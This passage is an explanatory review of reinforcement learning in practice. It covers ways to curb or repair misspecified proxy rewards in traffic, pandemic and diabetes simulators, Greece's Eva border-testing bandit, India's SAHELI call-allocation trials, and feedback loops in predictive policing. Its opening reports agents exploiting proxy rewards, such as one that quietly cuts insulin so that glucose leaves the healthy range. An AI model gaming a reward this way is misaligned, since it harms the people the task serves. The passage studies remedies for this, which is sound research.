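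A simpler penalty depends only on how likely each action is in a given situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. In the diabetes simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

| Training method | True reward in traffic (thousands) | True reward in pandemic |
|---|---|---|
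| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Proxy with penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward (impossible in practice) | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty on situations and actions prevented the disaster in both simulators. In the traffic simulator, it achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would bring. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only 11 per cent, while the best other version achieved 21 per cent.

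These results use the best value of λ for each method, which the team found by checking the true reward. A city couldn't do that, and a bad guess can lower the score sharply. Halving the best λ in the pandemic lowered the score to −27.16, and quartering it in traffic lowered it to −54.35. A cautious city could choose a large λ instead. At the largest value the team tried, the scores were −1.85 in traffic and −12.20 in the pandemic. Both are slightly better than the base policy, though in the pandemic there is almost no gain.

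A city could build a base policy for traffic by recording how people drive. For a pandemic, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the base policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and the strategies of real governments. Records of government strategies exist for COVID-19 but would be a doubtful guide to a different disease. The penalty also applies to any unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad. If most governments locked down too late, an agent that must stay close to their strategies will tend to lock down too late as well.

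### Correcting the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy reward instead of restraining the agent. Their method, preference-based reward repair, first trains an agent on the proxy. A person then watches two simulated runs, one by the agent and one by a reference policy, and says which is better. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits these answers, the agent trains again on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

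The method uses a standard formula for the chance that someone prefers run A to run B:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are the average speeds in the merge example, the formula gives an 87 per cent chance that a person prefers the run with the parked car. If people keep choosing the merging run instead, the correction can either lower the score of the parked-car run or raise the score of the merging run. The method favours lowering, because designers more often make a proxy too generous than too strict. Lowering the parked-car score by 4 reduces the chance to 11 per cent. The method also aims to leave the reward unchanged wherever the proxy already matches the person's preferences.

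In tests on the same traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a small grid world, the repaired reward led to better results than the reference policy every time. The method matched or beat all the alternatives, including the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues, though in traffic, learning a reward from comparisons alone did about as well. The method worked even when the reference policy was random, so a city could easily supply one.

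The comparisons are harder to supply. In these experiments, a computer produced them from the true reward, because paying experts for so many would have cost too much. The results show that the method can recover a hidden reward from a judge who applies it fairly consistently, but not that a person could reliably say which of two simulated 192-day pandemics was better. The team also tested noisier answers, but random noise is different from a shared bias, such as giving more weight to how a pandemic ends than to how it begins.

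A city would also need to decide whose answers to use. Suppose 60 out of 100 residents prefer an early lockdown and 40 prefer to wait. The formula treats this political minority as noise and scores the early lockdown 0.4 higher, exactly as it would if each resident were slightly unsure. An agent that maximises the score will then choose the early lockdown every time.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

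Liu and colleagues assume that nobody can say exactly what the true reward is. They consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With gains in standard deviations as before, the agent maximises:

r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(distance² − gain in proxy²)

With r = 0.8, a distance of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the earlier formula. The improvement comes from subtracting the part of the distance that the proxy gain already explains.

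In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the team tested each trained policy against 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their main method had the highest average reward and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations. It also did better in the worst case than the method from Laidlaw and colleagues, and stayed competitive on the benchmark's own true reward. Part of the advantage came from more thorough training of the network that estimates the distance, and this training also helped the older method.

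A city would still need a reference policy and a value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result in each simulation, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.7 for the pandemic. A city might do better to ask residents to rate a sample of ordinary days and compare the ratings with the proxy. That would estimate r for familiar conditions, which is what the method requires, although different groups would probably produce different values.

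Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the level of restrictions, and searches for the weights under which the policy does worst. In a public debate, officials could publish those weights to show which priorities a plan serves badly. But this version lost some of its advantage when the team evaluated it on rewards that included features missing from its list. In the pandemic simulator, the missing feature was political cost, so officials would have had to think of it before the method could show that a policy did badly on it.

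## Border tests in Greece and health calls in India: learned allocation in use

Two programmes have used learning systems to allocate scarce health resources to real people. In the summer of 2020, a system called Eva chose which travellers entering Greece to test for COVID-19. From 2022, a system called SAHELI chose which mothers in an Indian health programme got a phone call from a health worker. In its busiest two months, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. In India, randomised trials show that well-chosen calls keep more mothers listening to recorded health messages. The evidence that the calls also improve health is much weaker.

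### How Eva allocated tests

Greece could test only about 17 per cent of arriving households in August and September. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how the Eva system divided some 5,300 tests a day among 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Eva is a bandit algorithm that chooses which types of traveller to test and is rewarded for each infection found.

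Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region and the respondent's age group and gender. Eva started by grouping travellers into one type per country. Once a week, it used the lasso, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to find regions with more infections than the rest of their country, and made those regions separate types. Age and gender never helped predict infections, probably because one person answered for a whole household.

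Eva then estimated the prevalence in each type, meaning the share of travellers who were infected. Only about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive, so a single result could greatly change the raw rate for a small country. Eva steadied it with this formula:

estimated prevalence = (a + positives) ÷ (a + b + tests)

The numbers a and b come from countries under the same travel rules, and work like a positive and b negative results added to every type's record. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 199.6, a prevalence of 0.2 per cent. If 1 of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 2 per cent but the estimate is only 1.4 ÷ 250, or 0.56 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 test positive, the raw rate is the same but the estimate is 1.7 per cent, because more tests support it. The team found that the raw rates on 1 September were less accurate than assuming that no country had any infections.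 Eva updated its estimates daily using only the latest 14 days of results, since prevalence could change quickly.

Eva gave each type a score, called an optimistic Gittins index, that rose with both the estimated prevalence and the uncertainty about it. It assigned one test to the type with the highest score, recalculated that type's score and repeated this until the tests ran out. Because laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results, the scores would not have changed between assignments, and the same type would have received every test. Eva therefore updated the score after each assignment as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 0.5 per cent, each assigned test counted as 0.005 positives and 0.995 negatives. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the score fell until another type had the highest.

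The team also tuned Eva so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Without this exploration, Greece could have missed an outbreak in a country whose travellers it had stopped testing. A greedy rule, which always tests the types with the highest estimates, would have skipped about 40 per cent of the travellers Eva tested, though most of these belonged to types with a moderate risk. The average prevalence among the travellers Eva chose was about 20 per cent lower than under the greedy rule.

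### Estimating what another rule would have found

Greece used only one system that summer, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate how others would have performed. This is off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to judge another. Within each type, Eva chose travellers at random, so those it tested can stand in for those it didn't. The team's method, inverse propensity weighting, adjusts the infections Eva found in each type:

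estimated infections = sum of [infections Eva found × (chance of a test under the other rule ÷ chance of a test under Eva)]

Suppose 5,000 travellers arrive from three countries and Greece has 1,000 tests. Random testing gives everyone a chance of 0.2.

| Country | Arrivals | Tested by Eva | Chance under Eva | Infections Eva found | Estimate for random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 4 |
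| B | 3,000 | 375 | 0.125 | 3 | 3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.125 = 4.8 |
| C | 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 | | 15 | 8.8 |

Eva finds 1.7 times as many infections as random testing would. However, if one of the 25 tests on travellers from country C had been positive, that result would have had a weight of 8. Random testing would then have had the higher total, an estimated 16.8 against Eva's 16. To limit such swings, the team dropped the records with the largest 2.5 per cent of weights from both totals. This makes the estimate steadier but may slightly favour Eva, because the dropped records are those where the other rule would have tested many more people than Eva did.

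The team compared Eva with random testing, which was Greece's original plan, and with three rules that test travellers in proportion to a published figure for their country.

| Other rule | Infections found by Eva relative to the rule, August–September | Same, October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

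Nature Asia, summarising the published paper, reports that Eva found nearly twice as many infections as either random testing or rules based on such national figures, but the gain was that large only in comparison with random testing. The advantage shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31 per cent of them, and the choice of whom to test matters less as the share tested rises.

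The team withheld the actual number of infections for privacy. At about 5,300 tests a day, a positive rate of 2 in 1,000 would mean that Eva found roughly ten infected travellers a day, and that random testing would have found five or six. Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece* claims more in its title than these figures support, since they cover only infections found at the border, not those prevented among residents.

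One reason the published figures did so badly is that reported cases lagged behind infections among travellers, most often by about nine days. Bastani and colleagues also found that models using countries' cases, deaths and testing did barely better than chance at predicting which countries' travellers had a prevalence above 0.5 per cent. However, these predictions were judged against Eva's own estimates, which were uncertain, so even a good model would have appeared to make mistakes.

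None of the three rules used the results of tests at the border. The comparisons are therefore good evidence for using those results, but they don't show how much the more elaborate index or the exploration added. A simple rule that used border results, such as testing each country's travellers in proportion to their recent positive rate, would have been a more informative baseline.

### Which mother to call

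ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90 per cent of whom live below the international poverty line. Around 22 per cent of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can ring women to encourage them to keep listening, but *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) puts the programme's capacity at 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 women.

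The researchers use a restless bandit, in which every option can change at every step, because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them. In an ordinary bandit, an option changes only when someone chooses it. Each mother has her own Markov decision process with two states. She is "engaged" in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaged" otherwise. The reward is 1 for each engaged mother each week.

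Working out the best plan for thousands of mothers together would take far too much computation. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed scoring each option separately. Here, each mother's score, called her Whittle index, is based on a hypothetical bonus that the programme earns in every week it doesn't call her. The index is the smallest bonus that would make not calling her as good as calling. Each week, the health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

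For a mother who has stopped listening, and assuming calls have no effect on mothers who are already engaged, the index is:

index = γ × (q − p) ÷ [1 − γ × (s − p)]

Here p is her chance of listening next week without a call, q is her chance with one, s is her chance of continuing once she listens, and γ is the discount factor. The table applies this to three invented mothers, with γ = 0.9.

| Mother | Returns without a call (p) | Returns with a call (q) | Continues once listening (s) | Whittle index |
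|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Meera | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Rina | 5% | 7% | 90% | 0.08 |

A rule based only on next week's listening would give the call to Asha, because it raises her chance of listening by 30 percentage points. But Asha often stops and resumes listening on her own, so bringing her back gains only about a week of listening. Meera rarely returns without a call and usually stays once she does, so a call to her is worth more than twice as much as a call to Asha. Rina has the lowest priority for a call, even though she is the least likely of the three to hear next week's message.

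### The trial of 23,003 women

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week randomised trial of this approach. The team first estimated the probabilities from the records of 4,238 earlier participants. Few of these women had received a call, so the team grouped them into 40 clusters by listening pattern and pooled each cluster's data. They then assigned new women to clusters using registration details such as age, income and education.

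The main outcome was the number of "engagement drops". For each week, the team calculated how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up these differences. A woman who stopped listening for five weeks therefore counts five times.

| Group | Women | Calls a week | Engagement drops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit | 7,668 | 225 | 1,322 | 32.0% |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 7,668 | 225 | 1,843 | 5.2% |
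| No calls from ARMMAN | 7,667 | 0 | 1,944 | – |

Women in all three groups could still request a call. Listening fell in every group, so a before-and-after comparison would have made even useful calls look harmful.

The bandit reduced the decline in listening by 32 per cent, but the absolute change was small. Averaged over the seven weeks, the share of women listening was about 3.6 points below its starting level without calls and 2.5 points below it with calls allocated by the bandit. Each call added about 0.4 of a week of listening, about six times the gain from calling women in order of enrolment. That may be worthwhile for a short phone call.

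The bandit's advantage over no calls was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.044), but its advantage over calls in order of enrolment was significant only at the 10 per cent level (p = 0.098). The second comparison matters more to ARMMAN, which already has the health workers and needs to know whom they should call. That comparison also used a rather weak baseline. In the first week, the bandit directed every call to women who had stopped listening, while over a third of the calls made in order of enrolment went to women who were still listening. Calling non-listeners at random might have achieved part of the gain without any learning.

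### Later deployments and re-analyses

ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, review the five-year project and report that the system benefited more than 350,000 mothers. At 1,000 calls a week, health workers could have called at most about half that many mothers by the project's end in summer 2025, so the figure probably includes women whom the system assessed but did not select for a call.

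The team also switched the system to decision-focused learning. The original method predicts each mother's behaviour as accurately as possible and then ranks the mothers, whereas decision-focused learning adjusts the predictions to produce better choices of whom to call. A large error about Rina does no harm if she would be far down the list either way, but a small error about a mother near the cut-off can keep her from getting a call. To score the choices during training, the method uses off-policy evaluation on past records.

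Verma and colleagues describe a trial of this method with 9,000 women in three equal groups, two of which each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Decision-focused learning prevented about 560 of the 1,765 engagement drops seen without calls, or just under a third. The original method prevented 181, or 10 per cent. In the 2021 trial it had prevented 622 with fewer calls to allocate. One possible reason is that the health workers could now reach up to 60 per cent of each group instead of 20 per cent, so they had to ring many mothers with lower indices. The gain may therefore differ in a programme with a different ratio of calls to mothers.

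These trials are also hard to analyse. Whether a woman gets a call depends on how she ranks against everyone else in her group, so the women's outcomes are not independent, although standard tests assume they are. Most women in a calling group also receive no call, and variation in their listening makes the effect on those who do harder to detect. If a call raises the chance of listening by 20 percentage points and one woman in ten gets one, the group average rises by only 2 points.

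Mate, Wilder and colleagues reduce this noise by finding women who could have swapped groups without changing who got a call, then averaging over the possible swaps (*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, 2023). This cut the error by up to about 70 per cent in their tests. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues compare only the women the system selected with the women it would have selected in the control group, which usually made the margins of error less than half as wide (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, 2024). Their re-analysis of the 9,000-woman trial confirmed its earlier conclusions, which makes the effect on listening fairly convincing.

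### Does listening mean better health?

Listening for 30 seconds is a proxy for benefit, because a mother can play a message and ignore it, or already know what it says. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* describes a pseudo-randomised trial (assignment was not fully random) of the messages themselves in Mumbai's slums between 2015 and 2017. ARMMAN and its partners cite it as evidence that regular listening improves both knowledge and health, but the trial did not test whether a phone call that gets someone to listen more has the same benefits.

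Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues tested that link in *Beyond Listenership* (2025). They randomly split 34,453 women, who had enrolled in three successive months, into two halves. In one half, they used decision-focused learning to choose whom to call. In the other, they used the same system to identify the women it would have chosen, but didn't call them. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in asked her up to 23 questions about her health and her baby.

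| Outcome in the first two monthly groups | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| "Correct" answer about the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The team presents all three differences as statistically significant, but the one for iron misses the usual 5 per cent level. With 23 questions, we would expect about one to pass that level by luck even if the calls had no effect. A standard correction for testing this many questions would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three reaches. The results also leave out the third monthly group, where the team found no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that these women already listened more, so they had less to learn from extra listening. This is plausible, but the team proposed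 it after seeing the result.

The team interprets the birth-weight result as better knowledge among mothers, but the difference between the groups may instead reflect heavier babies or chance. About 99 per cent of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. An answer counted as correct only if the weight was 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 would have been marked wrong.

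The two groups also differed in who was eligible for the survey. Among the women selected for a call, the team surveyed only those who had answered it, about 77 per cent. It couldn't apply this filter to women it never rang. Suppose 30 per cent of women who answer calls take calcium, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and the health worker's call changes nothing. Measured calcium use would be 30 per cent in the called group and 25.4 per cent in the other. The real bias is probably smaller, because the survey was also by phone and so missed many women in both groups who don't answer calls. Matching women with similar Whittle indices may also have reduced it.

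A safer analysis would compare all the women selected, whether or not they answered. An earlier study did this and found no conclusive effect on health behaviour. Dasgupta and colleagues rightly object that unanswered calls dilute the result, but analysts can correct for this, and keep the benefit of randomisation, by dividing the difference by the share of women who answered. The calcium result is promising, but nobody has yet shown that the calls reduce anaemia, illness or deaths.

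### What an estimate can show and what needs a trial

Inverse propensity weighting suits border tests because the rule that selects a traveller for testing doesn't affect whether they are infected. A phone call, however, is meant to change what a mother does, and ARMMAN needed a control group to measure that change because nobody can observe the same mother both with and without the call.

Weighting also requires every relevant choice to have had some chance of happening. If the Whittle index always selects Meera and never Rina, the records don't show how Rina responds to a call, and the formula would divide by zero. Mate and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that repeated decisions worsen this problem, because the choices in later weeks depend on how everyone would have responded to earlier calls that nobody made.

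Where weighting works, researchers can compare rules using existing records. Bastani and colleagues used one summer's records to compare Eva with four other rules, without letting more infected people through the border. But the estimates assume that the same people would have travelled and that Greece would have imposed the same entry requirements under each rule, so they can't show what would have happened if a different rule had led officials to restrict different countries. A randomised trial captures consequences that nobody thought to model, but only for the rules it includes and the outcomes it measures. ARMMAN's trials therefore provide little evidence on how the bandit would compare with a rule that prioritised the poorest mothers.

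### What the systems were not told

Greece had to comply with European data protection law, so Eva's designers met lawyers and epidemiologists to decide what the form could ask. They left out occupation because they considered it invasive, though it might have helped to predict infection. Hamsa Bastani told Exemplars in Global Health that the team was surprised by "how little information was needed to get powerful results". Privacy precautions also limit outside checks, because the public data combine pairs of days and group travellers by country and port, and researchers need the Greek government's permission to see the rest.

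ARMMAN gave Google's researchers only anonymised records. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers used education and income to test for fairness. These limits protect women from misuse of sensitive data, but they also prevent anyone from checking directly whether women from disadvantaged castes get their share of calls.

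### Who goes without

A traveller whom Eva did not select for testing lost little and avoided one or two days of isolation while waiting for a result. The risk was to residents, such as hotel staff, who might meet an infected guest. The burden on travellers was greater when Greek officials used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' visitors needed a negative test before leaving home. Officials applied this requirement to ten countries. Arrivals from those countries fell by about 39 per cent, partly because tests were expensive and hard to get.

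In India, the women who are not selected for a call are the ones who lose help. The bandit in the 2021 trial chose women from only four of the 40 clusters in its first week, favouring clusters where calls were likely to succeed. ARMMAN defines risk by education, income and phone ownership, according to *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024). A woman who shares her husband's phone may be at high risk by this definition but have a low index, because a call is unlikely to change how often she can listen.

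The designers can reply that calling women who won't respond helps nobody, and that every woman still gets the recorded messages. This is a strong argument if the only aim is to maximize total listening. But the reward counts a week of listening equally for every mother, whether she has a high-risk pregnancy and no doctor nearby or a healthy baby and a clinic next door. ARMMAN could give some mothers' weeks more weight, but it would have to decide how much more.

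### Learning at someone's expense

When Eva explored by testing a traveller from a lower-risk country, an infected traveller from a higher-risk one may have entered untested. Residents bore that risk without a direct say, although they also stood to gain from earlier warnings. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani and colleagues say that they chose a method whose reasoning officials could follow. Their dashboards showed a range around each country's estimate, so officials could see that a country with a moderate estimate and a wide range might be dangerous. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about exploration, because the government had planned to test at random, which would have used even more tests on low-risk travellers.

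Control groups raise a similar question, because the researchers knew that some women would get no call. The usual defence is that a random draw was fair, since there were too few calls for everyone and good reason to be unsure which women would benefit. This defence is strongest for the first trial. Its participants had agreed to receive messages and calls, and the team treated it as a study of service quality. For the later health study, the team obtained approval from ARMMAN's ethics board, registered the trial publicly and asked participants for verbal consent.

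The calling system learned from past records and did not deliberately explore. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) presents a version that learns as it goes, but it was tested only in simulation. Caution makes sense when a mother may stay in the programme for only a few months and each call used for learning is one that someone else doesn't get. But it puts women like Rina at a disadvantage. The estimate that a call would raise her chance of listening by only 2 points may rest on a handful of old calls to women with similar registration forms. If ARMMAN reserved a few calls each week for randomly chosen mothers with low indices, it could find out whether the estimate is right, and some of those mothers would get a call they otherwise wouldn't.

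## Police patrols and data that the system creates

ARMMAN has little data on women it rarely calls, and police can similarly miss crimes in places they rarely patrol. An officer may notice a drug deal on the street they are patrolling but not on the next one. A program that sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes will therefore collect more records from those places, which can lead it to send patrols there again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from.

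The commercial programs best known for this problem, such as PredPol, did not use RL. PredPol forecast crime with a statistical model and flagged the places with the highest forecasts. It had no reward to maximise and did not explore. The problem arises when a system learns from the results of its own choices without exploring enough, so an RL agent rewarded for the incidents it finds would be just as vulnerable. Greece's Eva system reduced this risk by continuing to test travellers from places with low estimated prevalence.

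### Drug arrests in Oakland

PredPol's model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. It divides a city into small boxes and calculates:

crime rate in a box = background rate + sum over past crimes of [θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)]

Here θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω (omega) is how quickly the effect fades. If θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by 0.01 after a week. The formula counts every record as a crime, so it doesn't distinguish a box with more crime from one with more police looking for crime.

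Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this model on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city.

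Lum and Isaac then ran the published PredPol algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The forecasts for targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

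PredPol's main reply, reported in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, was that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of its choice of data, but the company also conceded the study's main point about drug-crime records. The study's comparison is also weakened because the survey measured drug use, while police also arrest people for selling drugs, which may be more concentrated. That could explain part of the gap in arrests, though a 200-fold difference would be hard to explain this way.

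### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident was in district A or B. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

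Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. The table shows one possible run, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing.

| Incident | Balls before (A, B) | Chance that it comes from A | Where the officer finds it | Balls after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | A | 4, 2 |
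| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

After five incidents, district A gets 71 per cent of patrols because of a few chance draws. More draws don't reliably correct this. Starting from one ball each, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

A longer starting record makes the result less random but preserves any bias in the record. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, an urn model starting with those counts would still send about 62 per cent of patrols to the first area.

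Ensign and colleagues prove that a district with slightly more crime eventually gets every patrol, for example if a visit finds an incident 11 per cent of the time in B and 10 per cent in A. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 balls in the urn, B's share would typically reach 60 per cent only after about 14,000 more incidents. The shift is faster if the program discards old records, because recent patrols then supply more of its data. In simulations of the two Oakland areas, when each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, all patrols were going to the busier area within 1,000 days.

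Residents' reports weaken the loop because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. The last column below applies the model's equations to a program that weights residents' reports and patrol records equally.

| Districts compared | Busier district's share of crime | Its share of patrols, using patrol records only | Its share of patrols, using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% chance of an incident | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
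| Oakland's two areas with most records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top area and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that residents' reports do not remove the error entirely, but in these cases the reports reduce it to between one and five percentage points. This result assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, the program will underestimate crime there.

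### Discounting what frequent patrols find

The team's correction gives less weight to incidents from places that officers visit often. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and they find an incident on half of all visits.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents found | 45 | 5 |
| Share of incidents kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents added to the data | 4.5 | 4.5 |

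The corrected data show equal crime. The urn version draws a second ball after each incident and adds a ball for that incident only if the second ball is the other colour. This is the same idea as the inverse propensity weighting used to evaluate Eva. The correction doesn't work for a department that always patrols the 20 boxes with the highest forecasts, because there is then no patrol data from the other boxes to reweight.

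Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol by filtering the incidents the program received, without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, the corrected forecasts were noisy but varied around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones swung widely and did not settle there.

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) account for how the number of officers in a district limits the crime they can detect. In their model, an officer can catch one offender a day, so a department whose five officers catch three offenders knows there were exactly three, but if it sent only three officers, it would know only that there were at least three. The team proves that without any assumption about how crime varies, an algorithm guaranteed to find a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers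 to each district in turn. If daily counts of offenders follow a standard pattern called the Poisson distribution, an algorithm can learn a fair allocation without such extreme exploration.

The team tested this assumption on crimes recorded in Philadelphia from 2006 to 2016, which fitted the Poisson pattern well. But those records can't show whether unrecorded crime follows the same pattern, and the assumption is most important in the areas that police observe least.

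### Fair every year, unfair overall

Elzayn and colleagues call an allocation fair if an offender is about equally likely to be caught in any district. An allocation that meets such a standard every day or year may still fail it over a longer period. Suppose inspectors look for dangerous wiring in two districts and find the same share of the faults in both each year. Over several years, they can still find a larger share in one district if more of its faults occurred in years when inspectors found a larger share everywhere.

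| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: faults found | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2: faults found | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both years | 54 of 120 (45%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |

District B had most of its faults in the year when inspectors found few. D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of bank lending, which *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) summarises. At every step, applicants who would repay had the same chance of a loan in both groups, but over the whole simulation their chances differed by group.

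The same project simulated "attention allocation", which is closer to policing. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes an agent that divides a limited number of units of attention among several places, where each unit can discover one incident. More attention also means fewer incidents at the next step, so each allocation affects how much attention is needed later. The measure of unfairness is the largest difference between places in the chance that an incident is discovered.

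RL can plan for these later effects. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several methods on the attention problem. It measured long-term fairness by how evenly incidents were spread across places. The method with the best short-term fairness was among the worst on long-term fairness and reward. A version of PPO that accounted for both kinds of fairness did best in the long term and kept short-term differences fairly small.

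The two aims don't always conflict. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) identifies a short-term standard, "benefit fairness", that can be compatible with long-term fairness. In the policing simulations of *FairSense* (2025), long-term fairness depended strongly on how much crime police discovered outside the hot spots, which supports the case for exploration. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that learn outcomes only for the people they select. Biased records also make it harder to build a realistic simulator for training such agents.

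### Did the forecasts reduce crime?

The strongest evidence in favour of predictive policing comes from experiments with real officers. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the earthquake model with police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The trials covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves. Each day in three Los Angeles divisions, the algorithm and an analyst separately marked boxes of 150 by 150 metres on a map, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know that there were two kinds.

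The algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did. In tests where officers did not use the map being scored, its boxes contained 9.8 per cent of crimes in Maidstone, 6.8 per cent in Sevenoaks and 4.7 per cent in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, compared with 6.8, 4.0 and 2.1 per cent for the analysts' boxes. In Southwest, though, the algorithm's roughly 4,700 boxes contained 46 crimes, so about 99 in 100 boxes had no target crime during the shift.

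The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols using its map cut crime by 7.4 per cent, while the effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. These estimates compare days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. Officers went there when they were free, so they could have spent less time there on days with many crimes because they were busy. This would make patrols appear to reduce crime even if they had no effect.

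The 7.4 per cent reduction is also surprisingly large. Preventing every crime in the algorithm's boxes in Southwest would have reduced the division's crime by only about 4.7 per cent, so patrols would also have had to deter a lot of crime outside the boxes. That is possible, since other studies have found that the benefits of patrols spread to nearby streets.

Because the maps were assigned to days at random, the crime counts can be compared directly. In Foothill, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day, respectively. These figures show no clear advantage for the algorithm, although a small one could have gone undetected.

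CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research, rates the study "very rigorous" and the method effective. The rating for rigour seems fair for the forecasting test, but the rating for effectiveness is too generous. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

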